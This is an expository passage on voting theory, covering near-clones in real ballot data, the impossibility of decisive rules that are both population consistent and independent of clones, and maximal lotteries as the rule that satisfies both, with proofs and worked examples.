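Large top cycles seem to be rare in political elections. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, in all but two of 538 American elections, and in all 328 Australian ones. The three elections without a Condorcet winner that they describe in detail, in Minneapolis, Oakland and Aberdeenshire, each have a top cycle of three candidates. Only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls from one voting website had a Condorcet winner, although in small polls pairwise ties, as well as cycles, can be the reason there is none.

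When few voters rank many alternatives, we can't assume that cycles will be small. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, assume a fixed odd number of voters, at least three, who each choose a ranking at random. As the number of alternatives n grows, the probability that the top cycle contains every alternative approaches one. For three voters, the probability that it leaves any out shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Random rankings are a pessimistic assumption, since members of a real panel usually agree to some extent. Still, a committee that ranks hundreds of proposals can be less confident of avoiding large cycles than a city that chooses among six candidates.

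### Near-clones in real ballots

Delemazure examined three collections of rankings. The first contains ballots from local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates. McCune and Graham-Squire (2023) collected these ballots in *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections*. Most of the elections filled several seats, and many voters ranked only some of the candidates. Delemazure kept only the complete rankings and applied single-winner rules to them. The second collection contains judges' rankings in figure-skating contests. In the third, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their opinions.

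| | Scottish elections | Figure skating | Deliberation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 1,070 | 48 | 2,581 |
| Voters per profile | 43 to 2,905 | 7 to 9 | 5 |
| Alternatives per profile | 3 to 14 | 14 to 30 | 4 |
| Profiles with exact clones | 0 | 22 (46%) | 943 (36.5%) |

None of the Scottish elections had exact clones. Leaving out incomplete ballots cannot have caused this, because adding those ballots could not create clones. Exact clones were common in the small groups, partly because only a few voters had to agree. But random ballots from five voters on four alternatives produce clones in only 17.3% of cases, so the similarity of the statements or agreement among the participants must also have contributed.

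Near-clones were common in Scottish elections. In the average election, 24% of voters separated the closest pair of candidates, and β for that pair averaged 0.44. Of all pairs that at most 20% of voters separated, 99.4% belonged to the same party. For candidates of different parties, 45% of voters separated the closest pair in the average election. In figure skating, the closest pair had an average α of 0.09 and an average β of 0.135.

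Delemazure then removed candidates and recalculated the winners under four rules. In the table below, two candidates are near-clones if at least one voter but no more than 20% of voters separate them. The Scottish elections had 694 such pairs. The deliberation groups had five voters each, so exactly one voter separated each of their 2,751 pairs.

| Data and rule | Exact clones: outcome changes | Near-clones: at least one removal changes the outcome | Near-clones: each of the two removals changes it | All pairs: at least one removal changes it |
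|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland, IRV | – | 6% | 0% | 24% |
| Scotland, Ranked Pairs | – | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Scotland, Borda | – | 16% | 8% | 28% |
| Scotland, plurality | – | 16% | 13% | 34% |
| Deliberation, IRV | 0% | 15% | 4% | 38% |
| Deliberation, Ranked Pairs | 0% | 17% | 4% | 38% |
| Deliberation, Borda | 9% | 29% | 7% | 46% |
| Deliberation, plurality | 9% | 27% | 8% | 52% |

In figure skating, removing a clone or near-clone never changed the outcome under any of the rules, because most contests had a clear winner. Delemazure left out Schulze's rule, expecting it to behave much like Ranked Pairs.

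IRV and Ranked Pairs are less affected by near-clones than Borda and plurality are, although the theorems guarantee almost nothing about near-clones. In Scotland, removing a near-clone changed the outcome in 6% of cases under IRV and Ranked Pairs, and in 16% under Borda and plurality. The difference between the rules is smaller across all pairs of candidates, so independence of exact clones seems to help with similar candidates too. Near-clones affect outcomes more in the deliberation groups, probably because in a group of five, one voter can turn a three-to-two majority into a minority.

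Many of the 6% under Ranked Pairs may be harmless. If there is a Condorcet winner, the outcome can change only when the winner withdraws and its running mate then loses to somebody else. A party may regret this, but it isn't vote splitting. It is more worrying when a losing candidate can change the result by withdrawing, which was possible in 2% of the Scottish elections under Ranked Pairs, 7% under IRV, 16% under Borda and 32% under plurality.

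The third column of percentages shows how often the weaker requirement fails. It rarely does, but it is a poor test of how a rule treats similar alternatives. In the deliberation groups, IRV failed it for 5% of the pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of the pairs that all five separated. When two alternatives are far apart on every ballot, one of them is usually a clear loser that can be removed without any effect. Failures of the strict requirement become rarer as two alternatives get closer, so that requirement is more informative in practice, even though no reasonable rule can always satisfy it.

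### Closeness of features

Another approach judges closeness by the alternatives themselves instead of by the ballots. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, do this for a method of training language models in which people compare pairs of AI outputs and an algorithm turns the comparisons into a score for each output. They describe every output by a list of numerical features and call two outputs approximate clones if their features are close, assuming that nobody values such outputs very differently. An algorithm is robust if adding a sufficiently close copy changes the existing scores as little as we like and gives the copy almost the same score as the original. The standard algorithm is not robust because it ranks outputs by their average share of wins against all the others, much as Borda's rule does. In one example with three outputs, a leads b by 1.59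 to 1.50 when we add up these shares, but after a copy of c joins, b leads a by 2.14 to 2.04. Their modified algorithm weights each output by the share of all possible outputs that are closer to it than to any other output in the data. A copy then takes most of its weight from the original and little from the other outputs, and they prove that the weighted algorithm is robust. They also tested both algorithms on descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of human judges. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard algorithm but had little effect under the weighted one, though this single test does not show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

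This result does not contradict Delemazure's impossibility theorem, because the scores may still change slightly, which can reverse a close contest. Delemazure suggests a similar compromise for voting rules that use chance, in which removing a near-clone may change each alternative's probability of winning, but only by an amount that depends on α or β.

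## Why no decisive rule without chance passes both tests

Among scoring rules that never give more points for a lower position, only the rule that always ties everyone is independent of clones. With three alternatives, two small profiles are enough to prove this for any choice of points.

### Two profiles that rule out every scoring rule

Suppose a scoring rule for three alternatives gives t points for first place, s for second and u for third. These can be any numbers, so last place may even be worth the most. Now a clone a′ of a joins an electorate that is evenly divided between a and b:

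| | Ballots without a′ | Ballots with a′ | Points for a | Points for a′ | Points for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile A | ab, ba | aa′b, baa′ | t + s | s + u | t + u |
| Profile B | ab, ab, ba, ba | aa′b, a′ab, baa′, ba′a | t + 2s + u | t + 2s + u | 2t + 2u |

Without a′, a and b tie under every scoring rule, so independence of clones requires b to tie with the higher-scoring clone once a′ is added. In Profile A, that clone scores s plus the larger of t and u, while b scores t + u, so s must equal the smaller of t and u. In Profile B, s must be halfway between t and u. These conditions can both hold only if t, s and u are equal, in which case the rule ties all three alternatives in every election.

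Under an ordinary scoring rule, giving any points for second place puts a ahead of b in Profile A. In Profile B, however, the clones split the first-place votes and need points for second place to make up for it.

Composite scoring rules fail too. Alternative b and one of the clones must tie for the highest total under the first list of points, so the same argument shows that all points on that list are equal. The argument then applies to the next list. By the theorem of Smith and Young, only scoring rules and composite scoring rules satisfy anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. A rule that satisfies these three axioms and independence of clones must therefore tie all the alternatives whenever there are three.

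### The general theorem

This argument needs reinforcement. Population consistency is weaker and allows rules that are not scoring rules, so the general theorem needs a different proof. Brandl and colleagues proved it for profiles that record the share of voters with each ranking. Brandl and Brandt carried it over to electorates with a finite number of voters. Their version says that no voting rule satisfies population consistency and independence of clones if it also meets these conditions:

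- **Anonymity:** only the number of voters with each ballot matters.
- **Homogeneity:** copying the whole electorate does not change the result.
- **Faithfulness:** when a single voter ranks two alternatives, the rule does not elect only the one that the voter likes less.
- **Continuity:** if a is the only winner whenever one or more copies of R join a fixed group of voters, then a is among the winners at R.
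- **Resolvability:** whenever several alternatives tie, there is a ballot that would leave a single winner if one more voter cast it.
- **An unlimited supply of alternatives:** the rule must work for any finite list drawn from an infinite set.

Here, "decisive" means resolvable. The original theorem instead requires that every profile with a tie have profiles with a single winner arbitrarily close to it. Resolvability and homogeneity together imply this, because copying a tied electorate a million times preserves the tie, and adding one voter who breaks it hardly changes the shares of the ballots. The original theorem also assumes composition consistency, although Brandl and colleagues noted that independence of clones is enough.

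The proof never uses continuity, and it uses the unlimited supply of alternatives only to derive neutrality. If a rule is already neutral, three alternatives are enough. Dropping faithfulness would not avoid the impossibility either. Without it, a rule could elect the minority's choice between two alternatives, but reversing every ballot would turn such a rule into a faithful one with the same other properties.

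### The proof

With two alternatives, the rule must follow the majority. Suppose it elected *b* when 60% of voters prefer *a*. Both alternatives win when the vote is even, by neutrality, so *b* also wins whenever support for *a* is between 50% and 60%, by population consistency. Since *a* wins when everyone prefers it, by faithfulness, population consistency implies that *a* wins whenever its support is between 50% and 100%. The two would then tie throughout the range from 50% to 60%, which is impossible under a decisive rule.

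Now take three alternatives, two of which are clones. Independence of clones reduces this to the case of two alternatives. If the third alternative beats the clones, it wins alone, and if it loses to them, it does not win. If it ties with them, it wins together with at least one clone. These facts and neutrality are enough to show that a and b are both among the winners in six electorates:

| Electorate | Ballots | Why a and b both win |
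|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc, bca, cab | Replacing a by b, b by c and c by a gives the same ballots |
| 2 | acb, cba, bac | The same renaming works |
| 3 | acb, bca | a ties with the clones b and c, and b ties with the clones a and c |
| 4 | abc, bac | The clones a and b beat c, and swapping them changes nothing |
| 5 | acb, cab, bca, bac | b ties with the clones a and c, and swapping those changes nothing |
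| 6 | All six ballots twice, and one more abc | Two ways of dividing the voters, explained below |

Electorate 6 has 13 voters, and a beats both rivals by 7 to 6. To see that a wins, divide the voters into two copies of Electorate 1, two copies of Electorate 2 and a single abc voter. Alternative a wins in each group. But we can also divide the same 13 voters like this:

- abc, bca and cab, where all three tie.
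- acb and bac, where b ties with the clones a and c. This is Profile A with c in the role of a′.
- abc, acb, bca and cba, where a ties with the clones b and c, and swapping b and c changes nothing.
- abc, bac, cab and cba, where c ties with the clones a and b, and swapping a and b changes nothing.

Alternative b wins in all four groups, so it must also win among the 13 voters. The proof would end here under reinforcement, because the first division makes a the only winner. Population consistency still permits a tie between a and b, so the last step shows that such ties are not exceptional.

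With three alternatives, a profile consists of six shares that add up to one, so it is a point in a five-dimensional space. Six points can be the corners of a solid region in that space, just as four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a solid tetrahedron. The first five electorates lie on the flat surface where a and b have equal Borda scores. Electorate 6, where a leads by one Borda point, lies off that surface, so the region with these six corners is solid. By population consistency, a and b both win everywhere in the region, so a profile in its middle is surrounded only by ties.

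The same building blocks also give a small example. Take 14 voters: two with each of the six ballots, one more abc and one more bac. Alternative b wins, because these are the voters of Electorate 6 and one voter who ranks b first. Alternative a wins too, since swapping a and b leaves the 14 ballots as they were. By resolvability, some fifteenth voter must be able to break the tie. But whatever this voter's ballot is, we can divide the fifteen into groups that all have b among their winners:

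| Fifteenth ballot | Groups |
|---|---|
| abc | Electorate 6; abc, bac |
| acb | abc, bac, cab, cba; abc, acb, bca, cba; abc, bca, cab; acb, bac; acb, bac |
| bac or bca | Electorate 6; two single voters who rank b first |
| cab | abc, bac, cab, cba; the same four again; abc, bca, cab; acb, bac; acb, bca |
| cba | abc, bac; abc, bac, cab, cba; abc, acb, bca, cba; acb, cba, bac; bca, cab |

By symmetry, a also remains a winner in every case, so no single ballot breaks the tie.

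### Accepting ties, or a dictator

The Pareto rule, which elects every alternative that no other alternative beats on all ballots, passes both tests because it gives up a great deal of decisiveness. In each of the three elections in the first section, with 12, 21 and 60 voters, it ties a, b and c. Adding voters never removes a winner and can create new ones. Even in an electorate of a million, a single ballot can be enough to elect an alternative that everyone else ranked below the same rival.

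If we give up anonymity instead, a rule can pass both tests and never tie. One example always elects the favourite of the longest-serving committee member present, though few committees would want such a rule. If two groups both elect a, the longest-serving member of the merged group was also the longest-serving member of one of the two, so this member ranks a first and the merged group elects a. Adding a clone of a candidate can only change which version of that candidate wins. The rule is even composition consistent.

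A less drastic response is to keep reinforcement and ask for less protection against clones.

### Clones that everybody ranks below the original

Goto's result about clones that every voter ranks directly below the original also holds without assuming that the voting rule is a scoring rule. Plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement and keeps exactly the same winners when such a clone is added.

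The proof starts from the theorem of Smith and Young, so only the points for each place remain to be found. In the cycle abc, bca, cab, the three alternatives tie. Adding a′ gives the ballots aa′bc, bcaa′ and caa′b, and a, b and c must still tie. Here a has a first, a second and a third place, b has a first, a third and a fourth, and c has a first, a second and a fourth. Their totals are equal only if second, third and fourth place are all worth the same. First place must be worth more, because otherwise a′ would be among the winners.

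The theorem does not conflict with plurality's vote splitting, which happens only when voters disagree about how to rank the clones. In an example from *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022), a beats b by 62 votes to 38. After a clone a₂ joins, 28 voters rank a > a₂ > b, 34 rank a₂ > a > b and 38 rank b > a₂ > a, so b wins under plurality. If all 62 of a's supporters preferred a to a₂, a would keep their votes.

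Goto also considers the case where a fixed share p of the voters with each ranking prefer the original to the clone, while the rest prefer the clone. Adding the clone must not change the rule's choice among the original alternatives. With two alternatives before the clone joins and p above one half, a rule meets this requirement if it gives 1 point for first place, 1 − p for second and 0 for third. Profile A is the case p = 1, which requires plurality, and Profile B is the case p = ½, which requires Borda's points, so no single list of points works for every p. With four alternatives after the clone joins, the only list that works for any p strictly between 0 and 1 is the one that ties everything.

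### Weakening composition consistency

A scoring rule may satisfy some parts of composition consistency. In *Consistency of scoring rules*, Öztürk (2020) identifies four conditions that follow from composition consistency and finds that two are compatible with reinforcement. One of them, "composition-consistency with respect to non-clone winners", leaves only plurality when combined with a monotonicity requirement. Öztürk also finds that another of the four, again with monotonicity, leads to scoring rules that always elect a plurality winner.

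Under plurality, if an alternative outside a clone set wins when the set counts as one alternative, it still wins when the clones run separately, because they can only divide their first places. But an outsider that wins when the clones run separately may lose when they count as one alternative, because its win may have depended on that division.

A rule might use positions without turning them into points. A rank-based rule depends only on how many voters put each alternative in each position. Brandl and colleagues report that Laslier proved in 1996 that no such rule is composition consistent if it never elects a Pareto-dominated alternative. Two elections with two voters each show the difficulty:

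| | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | abcde | cdeba |
| Election 2 | adcbe | cbeda |

Election 2 is Election 1 with b and d swapped. In each, b and d are both ranked second once and fourth once, so each alternative's position counts are the same in the two elections. A rank-based rule must therefore elect the same alternatives in both. In Election 1, {a, b} and {c, d, e} are clone sets that tie with each other, and a ties with b, so composition consistency requires b to be among the winners. In Election 2, both voters prefer c to b, so b must lose. No rank-based rule can meet both requirements, because position counts do not determine which alternatives are clones.

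### Consistency among the eliminated

Another approach keeps the clone condition unchanged but applies the merging condition to losers instead of winners. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2014), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules*, study rules that return complete rankings, with ties possible. Baldwin's rule satisfies their "consistency at the bottom", the last-place version of reinforcement. It requires that if two electorates share some last-placed alternatives, the merged electorate must put exactly those last.

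IRV satisfies it too, because first-place votes add up across electorates just as Borda scores do. The two 13-voter districts from the section on population consistency do not violate it, since IRV eliminates b first in one district and c first in the other.

If a rule is anonymous and neutral and meets a continuity condition, the theorem of Smith and Young now applies to last place instead of first, so a scoring rule must determine which alternative comes last. Freeman and colleagues also require that, once the last alternative is removed, the rule rank the others as if that alternative had never run. This leaves the rules that repeatedly eliminate an alternative with the lowest score. Of these, only IRV is independent of clones and returns the voters' ranking when they all agree.

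Baldwin's rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score, shows how the others fail. With ballots abc, abc, bca and cab, it elects a alone. If a clone a′ of a joins and the ballots become aa′bc, a′abc, bcaa′ and caa′b, then b and c tie for the lowest Borda score. If b is eliminated first, a and c eventually tie in the final round, so c can win.

The uniqueness of IRV depends on a strong version of independence of clones. This version requires that the final ranking, after we delete all clones except the highest, match the ranking from before the cloning. Freeman and colleagues left open whether other rules of this kind satisfy a weaker version that considers only the winner.

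In *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026), Goto and Nakada use similar conditions, without clones, to characterise Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule. Nanson's rule eliminates every alternative whose Borda score is average or lower. It satisfies only a weaker condition, that if two electorates both eliminate an alternative in the first round, the merged electorate does too. Suppose c is below average in two districts, while b is far below average in one and slightly above average in the other. Both can be below average after the merger, and the rule then eliminates both, although the districts agreed only on eliminating c. Goto and Nakada also prove that no rule in their family, whose rules repeatedly eliminate alternatives by Borda score, satisfies reinforcement for its whole ranking.

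Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, doubts that consistency at the bottom is desirable and proposes quasi-reinforcement instead. If every ranking that wins in one electorate also wins in another, quasi-reinforcement requires the merged electorate to return exactly the first electorate's winning rankings. IRV is the only rule that satisfies this together with anonymity, neutrality, continuity and two further conditions. The first is that if the last-placed candidate in a winning ranking is removed, the order of the remaining candidates still wins. The second is that, with m candidates, a candidate with more than 1/m of the first places never comes last.

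Lederer's condition is easier to defend because it requires the electorates to agree on more than a loser. In a single-office election, however, these results only explain what is distinctive about IRV, which is still not population consistent.

### Approval ballots

The impossibility theorem assumes that voters submit rankings without ties, so it does not apply to approval voting. Approval voting satisfies reinforcement because approvals add up, and whether it is independent of clones depends on how clones are defined.

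*Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (2024) uses a definition of clones for ballots with ties that makes clones interchangeable. If only one of them stays on the ballots, it makes no difference which one, apart from its name. On approval ballots, this means every voter approves either all the clones or none of them. Adding such a clone doesn't change any other candidate's total, and the clones always tie with one another. Under this definition, approval voting is therefore composition consistent as well as population consistent. It is also decisive, because one more voter who approves only a tied winner breaks the tie.

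Approval voting passes both tests only if we ignore preferences that the ballots leave out. Candidates count as clones only if exactly the same voters approve them, so the definition excludes the cases in which votes split. Suppose that everyone in the twelve-voter election with two versions of a approves only their first choice. The two versions then split the vote and b wins, as under plurality. This does not count as a failure, because a₁ and a₂ are clones in the voters' rankings but not in their approvals.

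The conflict returns when ballots allow both rankings and ties. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* proves that Approval-IRV is independent of clones. In each round, every voter gives a full point to each alternative at the top of their ballot, and the alternative with the fewest points drops out. Reducing a clone set to one member leaves every outsider's points unchanged. If voters instead divided one point among their joint favourites, adding a clone at the top would reduce the points of any outsider tied with it. But when no voter uses ties, Approval-IRV is ordinary IRV, so a candidate can win in both districts and still lose the combined election.

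## A rule using lotteries that passes both tests

Ties between alternatives are often broken by drawing lots, but the rules discussed so far don't specify the odds of that draw. A rule can instead return a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the alternatives, such as a 60% chance for a and a 40% chance for b. One such rule satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency, which no decisive rule without chance can do.

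### Both axioms for lotteries

A rule now assigns each profile a non-empty set of lotteries, which usually has only one member. If the set contains two lotteries, it also contains every mixture of them. Rules that don't use chance are a special case, in which a tie between a and b becomes the set of all lotteries over a and b.

Population consistency keeps its formula:

f(R′) ∩ f(R″) ⊆ f(R′ + R″).

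However, population consistency now applies only when the two electorates agree on a whole lottery. If the rule returns an even chance of a and b for each of two districts, it must return that lottery for the merged electorate too. If a's chance is 50% in one district and 60% in the other, and the rule returns no other lottery for either, the axiom doesn't restrict the result for the merged electorate.

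Independence of clones requires that adding or removing a clone not change the probability of any alternative outside the clone set. The clones' total probability therefore also stays the same, but the axiom allows any division of it among them.

Composition consistency also fixes the division. If the rule gives a clone set K the probability p(K) in the summary, and gives its member x the probability q(x) when only the members of K run, then x must receive

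p(K) × q(x)

in the full election. The rule must return exactly the lotteries that arise in this way. Brandl and colleagues illustrate this with a profile equivalent to six voters: two with the ballot ab′b, one with abb′ and three with bb′a. The clones b and b′ together tie with a, and four of the six voters prefer b to b′. If a rule gives a and the clone set an even chance, and gives b two thirds when only b and b′ run, then b must receive 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and b′ must receive 1/6.

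### Maximal lotteries

Write M(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y. The expected margin of a lottery p over an alternative y is the average of the margins M(x, y), weighted by the probabilities p(x). A lottery is maximal if its expected margin over every alternative is zero or more:

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every y.

No single alternative beats a maximal lottery in expectation. No other lottery does either, because a maximal lottery's expected margin over another lottery is an average of its expected margins over single alternatives. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery elects it with certainty.

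Germain Kreweras considered such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in detail in 1984. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists later rediscovered them or close variants.

Such lotteries always exist because of a theorem about games. In the relevant game, two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. The second player pays the first player one euro for each vote by which the first player's alternative beats the second's. If it loses, the first player pays the second at the same rate. Whatever one player gains, the other loses, and both have the same options. When there is a majority cycle, naming any fixed alternative is risky, just as always playing rock is risky in rock-paper-scissors, so a careful player chooses at random.

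As Brandl (2018) explains in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that every two-player zero-sum game has a value. The first player can guarantee winning at least this much on average, and the second can guarantee losing no more. If the game is the same for both players, the value is zero. The maximal lotteries are exactly the strategies that guarantee at least zero on average, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

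There is usually only one maximal lottery. With an odd number of voters, all the margins are odd, and Laffond, Laslier and Michel Le Breton proved in 1997 that the maximal lottery is then unique. With an even number, there can be several. For example, if there are two voters, one with the ballot ab and the other with ba, every lottery is maximal. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the margins that allow more than one maximal lottery as negligible among all possible margins.

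### The twelve-voter election

If the two versions of a are treated as one alternative, five of the twelve voters rank the alternatives abc, four rank them bca and three rank them cab. The first three rows of the table show each alternative's margins, and the last row shows the expected margins of the lottery that picks a with probability 1/2, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 1/3.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c |
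|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| b | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We find the lottery by choosing probabilities that break even against all three alternatives. Against a, the losses from b must equal the gains from c, so 4p(b) = 2p(c) and c must be twice as likely as b. Against b, 4p(a) = 6p(c), so a must be one and a half times as likely as c. The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. They also break even against c, since the last column gives −2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/6 = 0.

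This is the only maximal lottery here. It breaks even against everything, so any other maximal lottery must break even against it. Since a maximal lottery never falls below zero, it can do that only by breaking even against a, b and c separately, which means it satisfies the same equations.

Now restore the two versions of a. Most voters prefer a₂ to a₁, so a₂ wins with certainty when only these two run. Composition consistency therefore requires a₂ to receive the whole half and a₁ nothing. The lottery a₂ 1/2, b 1/6, c 1/3 still breaks even against a₂, b and c. Its expected margin over a₁ is

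6 × 1/2 − 4 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/3 = 3,

so no alternative beats it.

In any cycle of three alternatives, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Alternative a is the most likely because only c beats it and c loses heavily to b. The probabilities therefore do not measure how strong each alternative is. In the 15-voter election from the section on composition consistency, the clones b and c beat a by 7, a beats d by 5, and d beats the clones by 3. The maximal lottery gives d 7/15, b 1/3, a 1/5 and c 0. Schulze's rule elects both clones but not d, the lottery's most likely winner. The lottery gives the clones' whole share to b, which most voters prefer to c.

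### Why both axioms hold

When two electorates merge, their majority margins add up. If M′ and M″ are the tables of margins for the two electorates, then

Σₓ p(x) M′(x, y) ≥ 0 and Σₓ p(x) M″(x, y) ≥ 0 imply Σₓ p(x) [M′(x, y) + M″(x, y)] ≥ 0.

A lottery that is maximal for both electorates is therefore maximal for the merged one, which proves population consistency.

This also shows how the rule avoids the clash with Condorcet winners. In the nine-voter proof, the only maximal lottery for Group 1 gives each alternative a probability of one third, while Group 2 elects b with certainty. Because the two groups have no lottery in common, population consistency does not restrict the merged electorate's result, and a can be elected.

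A supporter of b may find this unsatisfying, because b has a one-third chance of winning in the first group and is certain to win in the second, yet has no chance when the groups vote together. If we recorded only which alternatives have a positive probability, the rule would violate population consistency. The version for lotteries requires less here, because an alternative can have a positive probability in both electorates without having the same probability in each.

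For composition consistency, suppose a lottery p is maximal in the summary, a lottery q is maximal within a clone set K, and the two are multiplied as the axiom requires. All clones have the same margin against an outsider, so the combined lottery's expected margin over an outsider depends only on the clones' total probability and is the same as in the summary. Its expected margin over a clone x is the sum of the margin of p over K in the summary and p(K) times the margin of q over x within K. Neither term is negative, so the combined lottery is maximal.

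Every maximal lottery of the full profile also has this form. Suppose the clones have positive total probability, but some other division of it would beat the present one within the set. Changing only this division would produce a lottery that beats the original in the full election, because the comparisons with outsiders cancel. The original lottery would then not be maximal.

The rule is also decisive, more so than plurality or Borda. There can be several maximal lotteries only when the number of voters is even, so adding any one voter leaves exactly one maximal lottery. For example, if a voter with the ballot cab joins the 14 voters in the previous section's tie, a beats both b and c by a single vote and wins with certainty.

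In the impossibility proof, b stayed among the winners there because the three-way tie in the cycle abc, bca, cab counted as a win for b. A maximal lottery gives b a probability of exactly one third in that cycle, so electing b with certainty is not an acceptable outcome. The two axioms are compatible because the lottery requires each of the three to win with probability one third, instead of allowing any of them to be chosen as the winner.

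### The uniqueness theorem

Brandl and colleagues proved that, among rules that return lotteries, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency. The proof assumes essentially the same background conditions as the impossibility theorem, and also that the set of lotteries contains all mixtures of its members. Brandl and Brandt also extended this theorem to finite electorates.

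The proof starts with two alternatives. Suppose that a share r of the voters prefer a to b, and the rule returns only one lottery, in which a has a probability λ strictly between 0 and 1. Now insert a new alternative a′ in the middle of every ballot, which gives aa′b and ba′a. This profile has two overlapping clone sets:

- If we group a with a′, the pair receives λ. The share of voters who prefer a to a′ is again r, so a receives λ of that, or λ².
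- If we group a′ with b, a stands alone and receives λ.

Both calculations must give the same answer, so λ² = λ, which means λ is 0 or 1. A rule could avoid this conclusion by returning several lotteries, but repeating the argument shows that it would then have to return every lottery. By neutrality it would also return every lottery when the shares are reversed, and by population consistency it would do so for every share in between. A decisive rule cannot have that many ties, so this can happen only when the vote is exactly even. Whenever the vote is uneven, one alternative must therefore win with certainty. Faithfulness and population consistency ensure that it is the majority's favourite.

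The next step extends this to longer ballots. In profiles where all rankings are almost equally common, the rule must allow the Condorcet winner to win with certainty. The 13 voters from the previous section, with every ballot twice and one additional abc, show how this works. Divide them into two groups:

- In the group with two acb and two bca ballots, b and c are clones that tie with a. The rule therefore allows a to win with certainty.
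- In the group with 3 abc, 2 bac, 2 cab and 2 cba, a and b are clones. They beat c by five to four, and a beats b by five to four, so a wins with certainty.

By population consistency, the rule must also allow a to win with certainty when all 13 vote together.

Suppose the rule returns a lottery that is not maximal, for example a with probability 2/3 and b with 1/3, although c has a positive expected margin over it. Replace a with two clones, a and a′, that tie with each other. The rule allows any split of a's probability between them, so a, a′ and b can each have one third. Then rename these three in all six ways and merge the six electorates. Neutrality and population consistency preserve the even lottery. In the merged electorate, the three tie with one another and c beats each of them by the same margin. This makes c the Condorcet winner, but the rule still allows a lottery that never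 elects it.

We can add many copies of a profile in which all rankings are equally common, since the rule allows every lottery for that profile. This brings the electorate close to balance, where the rule must also allow c to win with certainty, so it returns two quite different lotteries. As in the proof for rules without chance, the remaining steps show that such conflicts fill a solid region of profiles, which contradicts decisiveness.

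The rule can therefore return only maximal lotteries. If there is just one, the rule must return it. If there are several, the proof uses profiles arbitrarily close to the original in which a given one of them is the only maximal lottery. By continuity, the rule must then return that lottery for the original profile too.

A second version of the theorem replaces composition consistency with independence of clones and Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to win with certainty. Only maximal lotteries satisfy these two conditions together with population consistency. For finite electorates, Brandl and Brandt need only a weaker form of Condorcet consistency, under which the rule must allow any alternative that loses no pairwise comparison to win with certainty. But they add the technical condition that lotteries with fractional probabilities determine the whole set the rule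 returns. This version helps someone who believes in Condorcet's principle but has no firm view on how to divide probability among clones, because the other axioms determine the division.

*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) presents this second theorem as a possible way to resolve the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because population consistency is central to the case for Borda's rule. This resolution is unlikely to satisfy Borda's followers, because under maximal lotteries the balanced cycle in Group 1 still changes the nine-voter result from b to a.

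### What each axiom excludes

Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. Each alternative's probability is its share of first places. If two electorates have the same shares, so does the merged electorate, which makes the rule population consistent. It is also independent of clones, because adding a clone can only divide the first places that the clone set already had.

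Random dictatorship, which elects the first choice of a randomly chosen voter, fails composition consistency in the twelve-voter election. With all four alternatives, a₁ has three first places, a₂ has two, b has four and c has three, so a₂ receives probability 2/12. In the summary, where a₁ and a₂ are merged into a single alternative a, a receives 5/12. When only a₁ and a₂ run, nine of the twelve voters rank a₂ first, so composition consistency requires a₂ to receive three quarters of the 5/12, which is 5/16.

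| | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 12/48 | 8/48 | 16/48 | 12/48 |
| Shares that composition consistency would require of it | 5/48 | 15/48 | 16/48 | 12/48 |
| Maximal lottery | 0 | 24/48 | 8/48 | 16/48 |

Random dictatorship makes a₁ more likely than a₂ for the same reason that IRV elects a₁.

To see what population consistency excludes, replace every majority margin by its third power before computing the lottery. This gives large majorities more weight. The proof of composition consistency still works, because clones still have equal margins against outsiders. With three alternatives, population consistency survives too. With four it fails, as the following nine voters show:

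| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | adbc |
| 2 | cbad |
| 1 | cabd |
| 1 | dbca |
| 1 | dcba |

Here a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by one vote. Also, a beats d by 5 votes, and d beats b and c by 3 votes each. After the margins are cubed, a lottery that gives a, b and c equal probability has an expected margin of zero against each of them. Its expected margin over d is (125 − 27 − 27)/3, which is positive, so the cubed rule returns this lottery.

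We now add two more groups of nine voters. The second is the first with a renamed to b, b to c and c to a, and the third applies the same renaming again. The cubed rule gives the same even lottery for all three groups. In the merged electorate of 27 voters, however, d beats each of the others by 3 + 3 − 5 = 1 vote, so the cubed rule elects d with certainty. Cubing exaggerates d's one large defeat in each group, but when the groups merge, d's smaller victories in the other groups outweigh that defeat. Without cubing, the first group's maximal lottery assigns probability 1/3 to a, 5/9 to c and 1/9 to d. The other groups' lotteries are renamed versions of this one, so the three groups do not agree on a lottery.

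Fishburn's original definition allowed many such transformations of the margins, including one that ignores the size of a majority. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, give a separate reason to use the margins unchanged. With any other transformation in this family, the rule chooses a lottery in some elections even though another lottery would give some voters better odds and nobody worse odds.

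### Limits of the result

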